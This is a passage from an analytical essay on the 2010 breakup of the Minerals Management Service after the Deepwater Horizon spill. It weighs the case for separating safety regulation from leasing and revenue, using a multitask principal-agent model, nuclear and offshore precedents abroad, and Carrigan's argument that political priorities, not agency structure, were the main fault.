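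The lack of any means to stop a blowout was more serious, mainly because no rule required operators to have one. In its *Final Report* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which Obama set up in May 2010, found that the industry had spent billions of dollars on deepwater drilling technology and essentially nothing on dealing with a disaster. In 2010 crews were still fighting the oil with booms, dispersants and skimmers, as they had after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989. The commission recommended that future leases require operators to be able to contain a spill.

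After drilling began, MMS approved several changes to the well. It approved the last important one on 16 April 2010, four days before the explosion. BP was preparing for "temporary abandonment", in which the crew seals a finished exploration well and leaves it for another rig to bring into production. MMS's rules normally required the cement plug to sit no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to set it about 3,300 feet down, to avoid damaging a device called a lockdown sleeve at the top of the well. Before setting the plug, the crew would replace the heavy drilling mud above that depth with seawater. Seawater is lighter, so less weight would hold back the oil and gas until the plug was in place.

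An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The rules allowed a deeper plug only if it was at least as safe as the usual method. The official spoke to BP and accepted that the sleeve needed the extra depth, but the National Commission could not establish what, if anything, he had done to compare the risks. MMS had given him no training or procedure for making that judgment.

The approval is better evidence of inadequate skill than of concern for revenue. The official had an engineering reason for his decision, and the commission did not report that anyone pressed him about royalties or lease income. He may still have picked up a habit of quick approval from an agency that valued production, and separation might eventually have changed it.

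MMS had no say in many of the other decisions. It had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to check that nothing leaks in. The crew at Macondo ran the test anyway but misread the result, which was a major cause of the blowout. MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement. The National Commission listed nine decisions at Macondo that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available. Seven of them saved time. The Commission recorded MMS's approval for only one of the nine, the deep plug. A well-trained and fully independent official applying the same rules would have had little reason to see most of the others.

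MMS inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon on 1 April 2010, less than three weeks before the explosion, and reported no violations. This meant only that the rig complied with the rules they had checked.

Lack of capacity explains more about the inspections than revenue does. The number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, and the number of inspectors did not keep pace. The agency had no formal training curriculum for inspectors until after the spill. The National Academies observed that regulators and companies also put too much trust in the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency, even though earlier studies had documented its weaknesses.

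Even when inspectors found a violation, the fine was at most $40,000 a day per incident, while a drilling operation could cost more than a million dollars a day. Bromwich told Congress that only new legislation could make the fines meaningful.

### What the National Commission concluded

The National Commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP, the cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. It also thought that MMS's combination of duties had "led inevitably" to confused goals and had made the agency more vulnerable to outside pressure. A 1978 law required "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources, and MMS had to pursue this while protecting workers and the environment, without adequate guidance on how to balance the two. Over many years, the demand for lease revenue and the industry's wish for quick permits often pushed the agency towards development.

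Some of the commission's own evidence complicates this argument. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to manage the risks of all their operations, including contractors' work, under a documented safety system. The industry opposed the rule, and MMS did not adopt it until September 2010. MMS also proposed that companies report more accident data, but gave up after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported rate of deaths in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reporting of injuries, which suggested to the commission that many injuries went unreported.

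In both cases, MMS itself had proposed the stricter rule. A separate safety agency would have faced the same industry and budget office, although its director might have fought harder without a leasing programme to look after. The delay fits the commission's claim that the industry could weaken or block regulation, but it fits less well with the idea that MMS's staff cared only about production.

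The agency's funding also depended on people outside it. Over 20 years, the inflation-adjusted budget for its leasing, environmental and safety work fell or stayed level while deepwater oil production in the Gulf boomed. The National Commission concluded that responsibility was "best not assigned to MMS alone", because industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support better oversight. It added that even with money and political support, MMS would have lacked people with the right expertise. Carrigan also stresses a long shift in political and public attitudes towards production.

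The National Commission recommended dividing MMS's work among three bodies, one each for safety, leasing and revenue. Salazar had already ordered a similar division. The commission called his plan "a significant improvement" but thought it left the safety regulators too exposed to pressure for production and revenue.

Its proposed safety agency would have stayed in the Interior Department so that it could coordinate more easily with the leasing office, but Congress would have set out the agency's powers in law. The president would appoint a director with a relevant technical background, subject to Senate approval, for five or six years, which is longer than a presidential term. Engineers and inspectors would be on pay scales like those of the NRC, so that the agency could compete for them. Fees from the offshore industry would fund the agency. At the time, companies paid inspection fees of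 about $10 million a year, roughly 3% of the offshore regulator's budget.

The commission also wanted to protect environmental scientists from the leasing staff. The scientists would work in the leasing office, but under a chief scientist who reported separately to the assistant secretary responsible for offshore drilling. The chief scientist's judgment would carry significant weight in decisions about where to lease and on what conditions.

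Besides separation, the commission wanted operators of the most dangerous wells to submit a "safety case", as companies in the North Sea do. Each operator would identify the risks of a specific well and show how it and its contractors would control them. This would help where rules were missing, because regulators would not have to think of every dangerous procedure in advance. But the regulator would need staff who could tell a sound safety case from a weak one. The commission also asked the industry to set up its own safety institute to audit companies, and cited civilian nuclear power as one industry that had improved its safety this way.

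### Order 3299

*A New Horizon* (2010), a report by the department's inspector general, records that Salazar asked her on 14 May 2010 to find out whether MMS's policies or practices had specific deficiencies. Five days later, without waiting for the commission or any other investigation, he signed Secretary's Order 3299, which divided the agency. The Deepwater Horizon had exploded 29 days earlier, and the well was still leaking. Bromwich argued correctly in 2011 that the National Commission and other outside bodies had since confirmed the logic of the decision, but Salazar could not have known that they would when he signed the order.

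Before the spill, officials and legislators were discussing how to bring MMS's functions closer together. At a House hearing in September 2009, Salazar asked how the department could take a "less siloed approach" to leasing and royalty collection. The committee's chairman, Nick Rahall of West Virginia, had just introduced a bill to combine nearly all of MMS's work with the Bureau of Land Management's oil and gas programme in a new office. He thought it inefficient for one agency to lease and another to collect the money. In July 2010 the House passed an amended version of the bill that instead divided the work among three bodies. Royalties had been the main concern when Rahall wrote the first version, and his argument about them was still reasonable after the spill, but Congress now had a different problem it most wanted to solve.

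The department carried out the order in two stages, moving revenue first and dividing leasing from safety a year later. Bromwich said the staff needed time to work out how the new bodies would share information, so that the split would not disrupt leasing and permits. The staff also studied Britain and Norway, which had reorganised their regulators after offshore accidents. The federal Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) includes both the creation of the NRC and Britain's offshore reform among the precedents for separating safety from development.

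Under the new arrangement, a company in BP's position would deal with BOEM for its lease, exploration plan and environmental review. BSEE, the safety bureau, would review its drilling permits and spill-response plan and inspect the rig, giving it control over the steps closest to a blowout.

Environmental review stayed with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which was also responsible for leasing the seabed. BOEM was to have a chief environmental officer to ensure that environmental concerns received proper weight, but this officer worked inside the bureau. The chief scientist proposed by the National Commission would have had a separate reporting line to the assistant secretary.

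The order moved revenue collection furthest from the agency's other functions, though royalty collection was already the most separate part of MMS. The record of the Macondo well gives more reason to worry about the relationship between leasing and safety.

Keeping all three bodies in the Interior Department made coordination easier, and the National Commission accepted that placement even for the independent safety agency it wanted. In October 2009, Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman from California, had proposed a bill that would have taken MMS out of the department but kept leasing, revenue and safety together within the agency. MMS would no longer have answered to the Interior Secretary, but it would still have had a dual mandate.

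The order also created the new bodies without a statute, which Salazar saw as a weakness. The day before he signed it, he told a Senate committee that an agency of MMS's size "should not exist by fiat of a secretarial order". He wanted Congress to define its successor's duties in law. Several bills would have done so and required Senate approval for the new bodies' leaders, but Congress enacted none of them.

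BSEE therefore began without several protections the commission had recommended. Its director had no fixed term and did not need Senate confirmation. Its budget still depended heavily on annual appropriations from Congress. In July 2011, less than three months before BSEE opened, the House Appropriations Committee passed a spending bill without the $55 million increase in inspection fees that the department had requested.

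## The case for separation

The Department of the Interior quoted Salazar as saying that MMS's three missions had to be divided "for the benefit of effective enforcement, energy development, and revenue collection". He expected the breakup to improve leasing and royalty work as well as drilling safety. Bromwich, who ran the interim body that replaced MMS, said in his 2011 Interior Department testimony that the problem "should have been apparent from the outset". Honigsberg, a law professor, goes furthest, arguing that Watt's merger of revenue collection and oversight in 1982 "led directly to the BP disaster nearly 30 years later".

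Walker and Wellock, two historians on the NRC's staff, write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that the AEC's military, promotional and safety functions "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. The NRC exists because the AEC was split up, so they may be inclined to favor separation, but they also criticize many of the AEC's opponents.

Advocates of separation make four claims about agencies that both promote and regulate an industry. Work that is easy to measure crowds out work that is hard to measure. The agency's leaders tend to share its dominant goal. They settle conflicts between the two goals where outsiders can't see. And the public discounts safety findings from an agency with a stake in the result. These problems can arise without corrupt or careless officials, which is much of the argument's appeal.

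### Why measured work wins

The AEC could count reactors, but nobody could count the accidents that careful licensing had prevented. By August 1955, five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build nuclear plants. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC was pleased and rather surprised, while the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was less impressed.

Economics has a more exact version of Biber's prediction that agencies neglect goals they can't easily measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should reward someone with several tasks. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers would work harder on the basic skills tested, but critics feared they would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

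An employer can get more of a task done by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. If nobody can measure the task, only the second method is available. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can see whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's care. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract in their model is a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time.

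The same reasoning applies to a regulator. Suppose an official divides her effort between production (t1), which covers leases and royalties, and safety (t2). Her superiors reward each unit of effort at rates b1 and b2. The reward might be a promotion, a larger budget or praise from a congressional committee. Her effort costs her, in time and trouble,

½(t1² + t2²) + c·t1·t2

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a job is harder than the last. The number c, between −1 and 1, describes how work on one job changes the difficulty of the other. This is a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general cost.

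She adds effort to each job until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more. For production this gives b1 = t1 + c·t2, and for safety b2 = t2 + c·t1. Solving the two equations for safety effort gives

t2 = (b2 − c·b1) / (1 − c²)

provided that neither effort comes out negative. The reward for production appears in the formula for safety. When c is positive, a higher b1 means less safety effort, even though nobody has touched the reward for safety.

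The table uses invented rewards of 1 for production and 0.6 for safety.

| Arrangement | Production effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| One official with both jobs, c = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| One official with both jobs, c = −0.5 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Two officials with one job each | 1.00 | 0.60 |

When c is 0.5, the official with both jobs does less than a quarter of the safety work that a safety-only official would do. When c is 0.6, she does none. She is responding sensibly to her rewards, even though nobody has lobbied her or told her to ignore safety.

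Some of the gain from separation in this example comes from hiring a second person. A fairer comparison is between two officials who share both jobs and two who specialise. With c at 0.5, the pair sharing both jobs would together supply 0.27 units of safety effort and 1.87 of production effort. Specialising more than doubles safety effort, to 0.60, but cuts production effort to 1.00. Energy development would therefore benefit too, as Salazar promised, only if the government paid for extra staff or if specialisation brought gains that the model leaves out.

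Keeping one agency and rewarding safety as generously as production would be simpler, but it would depend on measuring safety work accurately. With both rates at 1, the joint official would put 0.67 into each job. Her superiors would have trouble judging how much safety work she had done, though, because a year without a blowout could be due to good inspections or good luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tying rewards to such a noisy measure exposes employees to risks they can't control. An employer has to compensate them for that, so the best reward for a poorly measured task is usually weak.

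The agency's superiors could also lower the reward for production to 0.6, which would raise the joint official's safety effort from 0.13 to 0.40 but reduce her production effort from 0.93 to 0.40. Telling a dual-mandate agency to balance its goals has roughly this effect, if the instruction works. Separation lets the government keep rewarding production strongly, because the safety official no longer responds to that reward.

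MMS had an unusually direct reason to care about revenue, even under a director with no interest in the oil industry. From 1993, according to Honigsberg, it could pay for part of its budget out of the money it collected. From 1998, these collections often supplied 40–50% of its discretionary budget.

Honigsberg also cites staffing figures from the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, MMS had 60 inspectors for 3,795 production platforms in the Gulf, or about 63 platforms per inspector. Off the Pacific coast, it had 10 inspectors for 23 facilities. This contrast is consistent with inspection suffering where production was most valuable, but it might also reflect local politics, since Louisiana welcomed drilling and the Pacific coast states resisted it.

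### Whether the two jobs compete or help each other

Supporters and opponents of a dual mandate can both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about c.

A positive c means that work on one job makes the other harder. The simplest reason is that time spent preparing a lease sale can't be spent on a well design. Political goodwill can also run short. A director who has just persuaded the governor of Louisiana to support a sale may not want to use her remaining influence on a fight over inspection fees.

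A negative c means that each job makes the other easier, as when a geologist's work on a lease helps a safety inspector. In the example, with c at −0.5, an official with both jobs puts 1.47 into safety and an official with only the safety job puts in 0.60, so separation would cut safety effort by more than half. A stronger reward for production would also raise the joint official's effort on safety, because work on production would teach the official things that are useful for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom find the same pattern in teaching, where schools have more reason to reward test scores if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

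In the example, an official with both jobs does less safety work than an official with safety alone whenever c is positive, and more whenever c is negative. If both arrangements have the same number of staff, the conflict must be stronger for separation to increase safety work: two specialists supply more safety effort than two officials who share both jobs only if c is above one-third. A larger reward for production would lower that threshold, but c would still have to be positive. Proving that MMS cared a great deal about royalties therefore shows that b1 was large, but not that the jobs competed.

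The advocates' writing contains evidence both for and against separation. Walker and Wellock call the AEC's functions incompatible and, in the same sentence, "in many ways inseparable." In his testimony, Bromwich insists on dividing MMS's missions, but also refers to "the crucial need for information-sharing" among the people who would carry them out.

One way to reconcile these statements is to let c differ between levels of an agency. Knowledge from the leasing side mostly helps an engineer reviewing a well file. A director has to handle budgets, deadlines and angry senators with limited attention and goodwill, so promotion and regulation are more likely to compete at that level. If this is right, the best arrangement would give the two functions separate leaders while their engineers continued to share data. Separate agencies can share data too, but they have to plan for it.

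Another result in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper seems to favour separation more directly. It concerns an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers. If one worker is to put in more effort than the other, the best plan gives that worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker those that are hardest to measure. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable tasks without drawing effort away from the others. Applied to MMS, this would separate royalties and lease sales from safety.

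Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their job-design model leaves out complementarities among a worker's tasks. The model therefore excludes the main benefit that defenders of a combined agency claim. Their result is a good reason to separate jobs that don't help each other, but it doesn't show whether leasing and safety are such jobs.

The historical evidence about the sign of c is only rough. MMS was short of inspectors during the deepwater boom, as we would expect if c were positive. But MMS did not fully control its budget, so the shortage is weak evidence of how it would have chosen to divide its effort.

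The AEC's reaction to the National Environmental Policy Act is more informative, but it somewhat complicates the case for separation. Walker and Wellock write that the agency took a narrow view of its duties partly because its regulatory staff was "all but overwhelmed" by reactor applications, so one part of regulation crowded out another. A separate safety agency still has applications to process, and outsiders can count how long each one takes. Removing lease sales and royalties takes away some of the measurable work that competes with safety, but the agency still has to process permits.

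### Who runs the agency

In the model, superiors set the rewards, so in a real agency much depends on what its leaders want. The AEC's leaders wanted reactors built. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the benefits of nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock say that this opinion was common among AEC officials. Lewis Strauss, the chairman at the time, had predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", a hope that neither the rest of the agency nor the industry shared. Glenn Seaborg, chairman from 1961 to 1971, said that nuclear power looked "like Mr. Clean" next to coal.

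Congress also pushed the AEC to develop reactors faster. In 1956 two Democrats on the Joint Committee, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the government build six pilot plants of different designs. They thought private companies were moving too slowly and that Britain and the Soviet Union were getting ahead. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, replied that the civilian programme had already achieved more than he had expected. The bill narrowly failed, but it left the AEC under great pressure to show results. Both sides wanted more reactors but disagreed about who should build them.

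These officials cared about safety. They knew that a serious accident could destroy the industry or set it back by many years, which gave them their own reason to prevent one. This incentive is one of the better arguments for trusting a dual-mandate agency. But it is weaker when the promoter thinks an accident is unlikely, and AEC leaders thought a disaster was very unlikely. Someone who has given his career to a technology may misjudge that probability, even if he is sincere.

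The AEC's early regulators also had little evidence to work from. They did not know exactly how radiation would change the materials in a reactor, or how well steel would last under stress. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". An official's hopes can affect such a judgment more easily than they can affect a measurement, so the advocates' case for separation is strongest for new technologies.

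Honigsberg argues more generally that agency heads consider the president's policies when they make decisions, because the president appoints and removes them. In 1982 the policy was to produce more domestic oil, and Watt designed MMS to serve it. But a president also appoints the head of a separate safety agency and can choose someone who dislikes regulation. Even so, that director's job doesn't include promoting production, so she can't cite a record lease sale as evidence of success, and critics can judge her on safety alone.

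Schlesinger's chairmanship of the AEC is evidence that even a dual-mandate agency can get a leader who takes regulation seriously. Advocates of separation would answer that the public had to wait 17 years for him. With the 1974 law, Congress tried to make the regulator's independence depend less on luck. A 2014 Nuclear Regulatory Commission blog post lists a five-member commission, bipartisan appointments and a substantial research budget among the safeguards of that independence. These protections came with separation, but Congress could have written most of them into the law for a combined agency.

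### Trade-offs made in private

When one person is responsible for both promotion and safety, she can sacrifice safety without anyone outside the agency learning that the two goals conflicted. If the goals belong to separate agencies, the promoters have to ask the regulators for what they want, and a refusal is recorded in letters and perhaps in testimony before Congress.

Walker and Wellock write that the AEC wanted to avoid a public debate about emergency core cooling that could slow what they call the "bandwagon market", the rush of reactor orders at the time. The commissioners decided to publish interim criteria before their own task force had completed its study. The historians think the AEC should have admitted that the problem might be serious and taken the time to evaluate it. Its haste made its critics' accusations more believable.

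The AEC's reasoning is clearer in the dispute about warm water from nuclear plants. The AEC claimed that it had authority only over radiation, and the Department of Justice and the federal courts agreed. But when members of Congress offered bills to widen that authority, the AEC opposed them unless plants that burned fossil fuels faced the same conditions. It feared that the cost of cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage.

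A body responsible only for safety and the environment would have had no official reason to worry about nuclear power's market share. It might still have reached the AEC's position, because rules for nuclear plants alone could have pushed utilities towards coal plants, which warmed rivers too and also polluted the air. Congress eventually passed a law that covered most fossil-fuel plants as well as nuclear ones. By 1971 most of the nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways included cooling systems, largely because utilities had found lawsuits and delays more expensive than cooling towers.

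Separation makes such bargains easier to see only if the two agencies have no common superior who can settle them privately. Salazar's reform left all three new bodies under the Interior Secretary. Honigsberg calls the wall between revenue and oversight "thin" and asks whether a Secretary might still press for more money at the expense of safety.

### The verdict of an interested judge

A safety agency has to be right, and people also have to believe it. The AEC had trouble convincing people even when it may have been right.

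In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, attacked the AEC's limits on radiation from nuclear plants. They estimated that if everyone in the United States received the permitted population dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The AEC replied that the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence, and that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from much higher doses. Most specialists in radiation protection sided with the AEC. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1% of that permitted in gases.

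In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design objectives that would in effect cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. The industry and radiation specialists protested. Many critics were unmoved because they doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits, a problem that better rules could not solve.

The public's suspicion can be reasonable even if every official is honest. Suppose that 80 out of 100 reactor designs are safe. A disinterested reviewer passes 72 of the safe designs and mistakenly passes 2 of the 20 unsafe ones, so about 3% of the designs she approves are unsafe. A reviewer who hopes the industry will grow gives more designs the benefit of the doubt. He passes 76 of the safe designs and 12 of the unsafe ones, so about 14% of the designs he approves are unsafe. Someone living near a proposed plant therefore has good reason to worry more if all they know is that the second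 reviewer, rather than the first, approved it.

When a regulator also promotes an industry, even a company with a sound design is harmed, because the regulator's approval is less credible. This helps to explain why the nuclear industry and its opponents both welcomed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC post. They wanted different things from it, and the post acknowledges that the NRC has struggled to satisfy both ever since.

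It is harder to say how much of the distrust came from the dual mandate. Walker and Wellock quote a college student who had watched a debate between an AEC critic and Victor Bond, a radiation expert from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The student said Bond sounded good but nobody could believe him because "He works for the government." The historians link this attitude to the Vietnam War and a wider loss of faith in established institutions. An expert at a separate regulator would also work for the government, so separation could have removed only part of the student's objection.

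### How far apart the two roles should be

People who accept the case for separation still disagree about how to divide an agency. About a week before he signed the order that divided MMS in three, Salazar had proposed dividing it in two. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Response to Secretary Salazar's Splitting of Minerals Management Service* (2010) welcomed the change. The campaign group's director, Kierán Suckling, said the earlier plan would have kept environmental permitting in the same division as revenue collection and done nothing about the conflict of interest. The order separated environmental permitting from revenue collection, but it left environmental review in the bureau that sold the leases.

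Others thought the Interior Department itself was part of the problem. *Why the Breakup of MMS Won't Work*, published by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) the day after the order, argued that the break-up "only papers over deeper problems". PEER wanted an independent review and leadership from the president.

Honigsberg suggests that a law or an executive order might separate revenue collection from regulatory oversight in every federal agency. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, both oversees timber cutting on public land and collects the receipts. These were an estimated $55.4 million in fiscal year 2007, compared with about $4.5 billion in royalties from onshore minerals. The smaller timber receipts probably create less temptation, but he thinks any such conflict can lead an agency head to favour commerce over a fragile environment.

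Honigsberg also points out that Watt never merged the two functions for drilling on land. From 1982 to 2010, MMS collected the onshore revenue while the Bureau of Land Management oversaw the operations. Honigsberg argues that if Watt had really thought the combination was more efficient, he would have used it onshore as well. This is a fair challenge to Watt's reasoning. The arrangement could also have allowed a useful comparison between a split system and a merged one under the same department, but Honigsberg gives no accident or enforcement figures for either. Even those figures would be hard to compare, because a well on land and a well under 5,000 feet of water pose very different risks.

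### The rule and the examples abroad

Advocates can also cite an international norm. Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The country must also take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organisation concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy.

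Article 8 is good evidence that governments came to regard separation as sound practice, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, since countries can agree on a principle without having tested it. The wording leaves room for argument because it requires separate functions but doesn't specify separate ministries. Countries review each other's reports at regular meetings, but the convention doesn't penalize those that fall short. Japan was a party to it for years while its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

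Bromwich told Congress that Britain and Norway had carried out "similar reforms following their own offshore accidents". It is hard to learn from such reforms because, as his testimony also shows, the Interior Department made many other changes while it was dividing MMS. It introduced new drilling rules, required companies to adopt safety-management systems, created an investigations unit and began formal training for inspectors. When it advertised for inspectors and engineers, it received more than 500 applications in two weeks. Bromwich said that "true reform" required a change of culture as well as new agencies. If offshore safety had improved the next year, nobody could have said how much of the improvement came from the split, and the same problem applies to the British and Norwegian reforms.

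On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible both for developing the country's oil and gas and for overseeing safety on the platforms. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the department's inspections superficial and its inspectorate understaffed. He recommended moving safety oversight to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, and the government did so in 1991.

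Cullen made more than 100 recommendations, and the transfer was only one of them. Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of each installation to submit a safety case, the kind of document that the National Commission later wanted for dangerous American wells. The inspectorate also grew, and companies had to install better protection against fires and pipeline leaks. The Health and Safety Executive has kept a detailed database of oil and gas leaks since 1992, but no equally detailed record exists from when the Department of Energy was the regulator. The database can therefore show how leaks changed under the new system, but not whether the transfer caused the change. The new regulator also brought experience with onshore chemical plants, so Britain changed its regulator's skill and independence at the same time.

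The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate managed the country's oil resources and also supervised safety. On 1 January 2004 the government moved the safety work to a new Petroleum Safety Authority. Bromwich's description fits this case loosely. Norway's worst offshore accident, the capsizing of the Alexander L. Kielland platform, killed 123 people in 1980, nearly 24 years before the split. The 2004 reform was part of a wider reorganisation of Norwegian inspectorates.

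Norway's split of its petroleum directorate was also a smaller change than it looks. The directorate's safety staff already answered to a different ministry from its resource staff, and Norway had long made companies responsible for managing their own risks under general safety goals. The new authority also took on petroleum plants on land. Norway has surveyed risk on its offshore installations since about 2000, so it has figures from before and after the split. Serious leaks of oil and gas fell in the middle of the decade, but the industry had begun its own campaign to reduce them in 2003. In November 2004, a gas blowout beneath the Snorre A platform came close to a disaster, but this was less than a year after the split, too early to be a fair test of the new authority.

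Japan's Fukushima disaster is the case closest to the AEC. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the government, the regulators and the plant's owner had colluded. It also warned that changing the names of institutions would not be enough.

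In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority, led by a chairman and four commissioners. The authority was attached to the Ministry of the Environment, and the law guaranteed its independence. The law also restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so the reform addressed regulatory capture as well as the conflict between promotion and regulation. In 2013 the authority introduced much tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and applied them to existing reactors.

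Japan had 54 reactors before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected an application to restart a reactor for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the second unit of the Tsuruga plant. The refusal is better evidence of independence than an organisation chart, because the plant's owner wanted the restart and government energy policy favoured restarting reactors. But the authority was applying standards that its predecessor did not have, after an accident that had changed what the Japanese public would accept. And although delays and refusals indicate how strict a regulator is, they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented.

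## The case that structure was not the main fault

The reforms abroad leave the effect of separation uncertain, and some critics think separation addresses the wrong problem. Christopher Carrigan makes the fullest case for this in *Structured to Fail?*, his 2012 Harvard dissertation, published as a book in 2017. He argues that MMS put production ahead of safety mainly because Congress, presidents and the public wanted it to.

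The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, supported breaking up MMS but told Congress in 2010 that the worst problems were the movement of staff between the agency and the industry and the agency's reliance on the industry's expertise. It also warned that a shortage of resources could cripple the new bureaus.

### Scores for 144 agencies

Carrigan first asked whether regulators with several purposes generally do worse, or whether people just remember the disasters. He used ratings that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, and his data covered 1,062 programmes. Each rating included a score from 0 to 100 for results against the programme's goals. He averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more money.

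| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored about nine points lower than the other two groups combined. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning. Adjusting for political leaning mattered because the Bush administration, which ran the ratings, gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. A difference in leaning like that between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to about 11 points, more than the gap associated with having several purposes.

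These results seem to favour separation, but other details fit the usual argument for it less well. The agencies' regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, whereas the other programmes should have scored higher if the agencies had neglected regulation for their sake. Carrigan also tested whether conflicting goals confuse staff. In government surveys, 29% of employees at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Allowing for this difference reduced the performance gap by only 14%.

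The study can't settle the argument about MMS. The averages could be equal even if some agencies sacrificed regulation and others sacrificed their other programmes. Carrigan also included any agency that had both a regulatory programme and another kind, such as grants or research, so his 38 agencies did not necessarily promote the industries they regulated. The scores measured whether programmes met their goals, and a Cato Institute review of the book points out that a regulator that efficiently destroyed an industry might score well.

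Even if agencies that combine two tasks do perform worse than others, that wouldn't prove that splitting them would help. Congress may give both tasks to one agency because each depends on the other, and such work may be hard whichever agencies do it.

### The wall between revenue and safety

Carrigan's figures show that MMS's revenue staff and the people who supervised drilling mostly worked in different states. In September 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineering and investigation staff worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado.

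The Interior Department had separated the two groups on purpose. Before 1982 the Geological Survey both supervised drilling and collected royalties, through 11 regional offices. It was an agency of scientists that put the technical work first and neglected the royalties, so a dual mandate had already done harm in the opposite direction.

The separation between MMS's offshore division and its royalty staff was effective enough to hinder royalty collection. When a company's report of its oil and gas output didn't match the government's measurements, the company often had to file a correction. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that the offshore division did not pass these corrections on to the royalty staff, who might not learn for years whether the company had paid the right amount. Carrigan thinks this is hard to reconcile with the claim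 that MMS weakened regulation to raise revenue.

He also questions Honigsberg's argument that MMS had a financial motive because it could keep some of what it collected. According to Carrigan, the money came from an extra $2 an acre in rent on leases that were not yet producing oil or gas, and Congress decided in advance how much of it MMS could keep. In fiscal year 1998, the agency expected to pass $27 million of the extra rent on to the Treasury. Approving wells quickly would have reduced the number of leases paying this rent, so the arrangement gave MMS no reason to be lenient about permits. It did give the agency some reason to sell more leases, because Congress could let it keep more in later years if rents grew.

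The rent money also helped pay for oversight. The offshore division's budget, adjusted for inflation, fell by 38% over the 15 years to 1997. That year Congress let the division spend the rent money on its core work, and its budget grew by 34% over the next 12 years.

### What leasing and safety gained from each other

Carrigan is more cautious about the other combination, leasing and safety. The two shared a division because the earlier split between the Bureau of Land Management and the Geological Survey had led to delays and a backlog of applications.

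At MMS, a single environmental study could help staff value an area of seabed, decide whether to lease it and regulate drilling there. The specialists who identified promising areas also advised the regulators once a company had found oil. The Interior Department took a year longer to separate leasing from safety than to move the revenue staff, because the work of the two was "tightly interconnected".

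Carrigan concedes that working so closely together made it possible for development to crowd out safety. It could also have let safety staff slow down the lease sales. He thinks politics decided which goal took priority.

### How Congress and presidents set the priority

Carrigan's best evidence for this is the timing. MMS kept the same basic structure from 1982 to 2010, but the political priorities around it changed in the mid-1990s. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counts the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of them included a substantial discussion of offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years only one did, and it was mainly about drilling on land.

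Budgets changed in a similar way. Until 1996, Congress cut all of the offshore division's programmes, but it cut regulation least, by about 2% a year after inflation, compared with 7% for the programme that looked for areas to drill. After 1996, all the programmes grew, and regulation grew most slowly.

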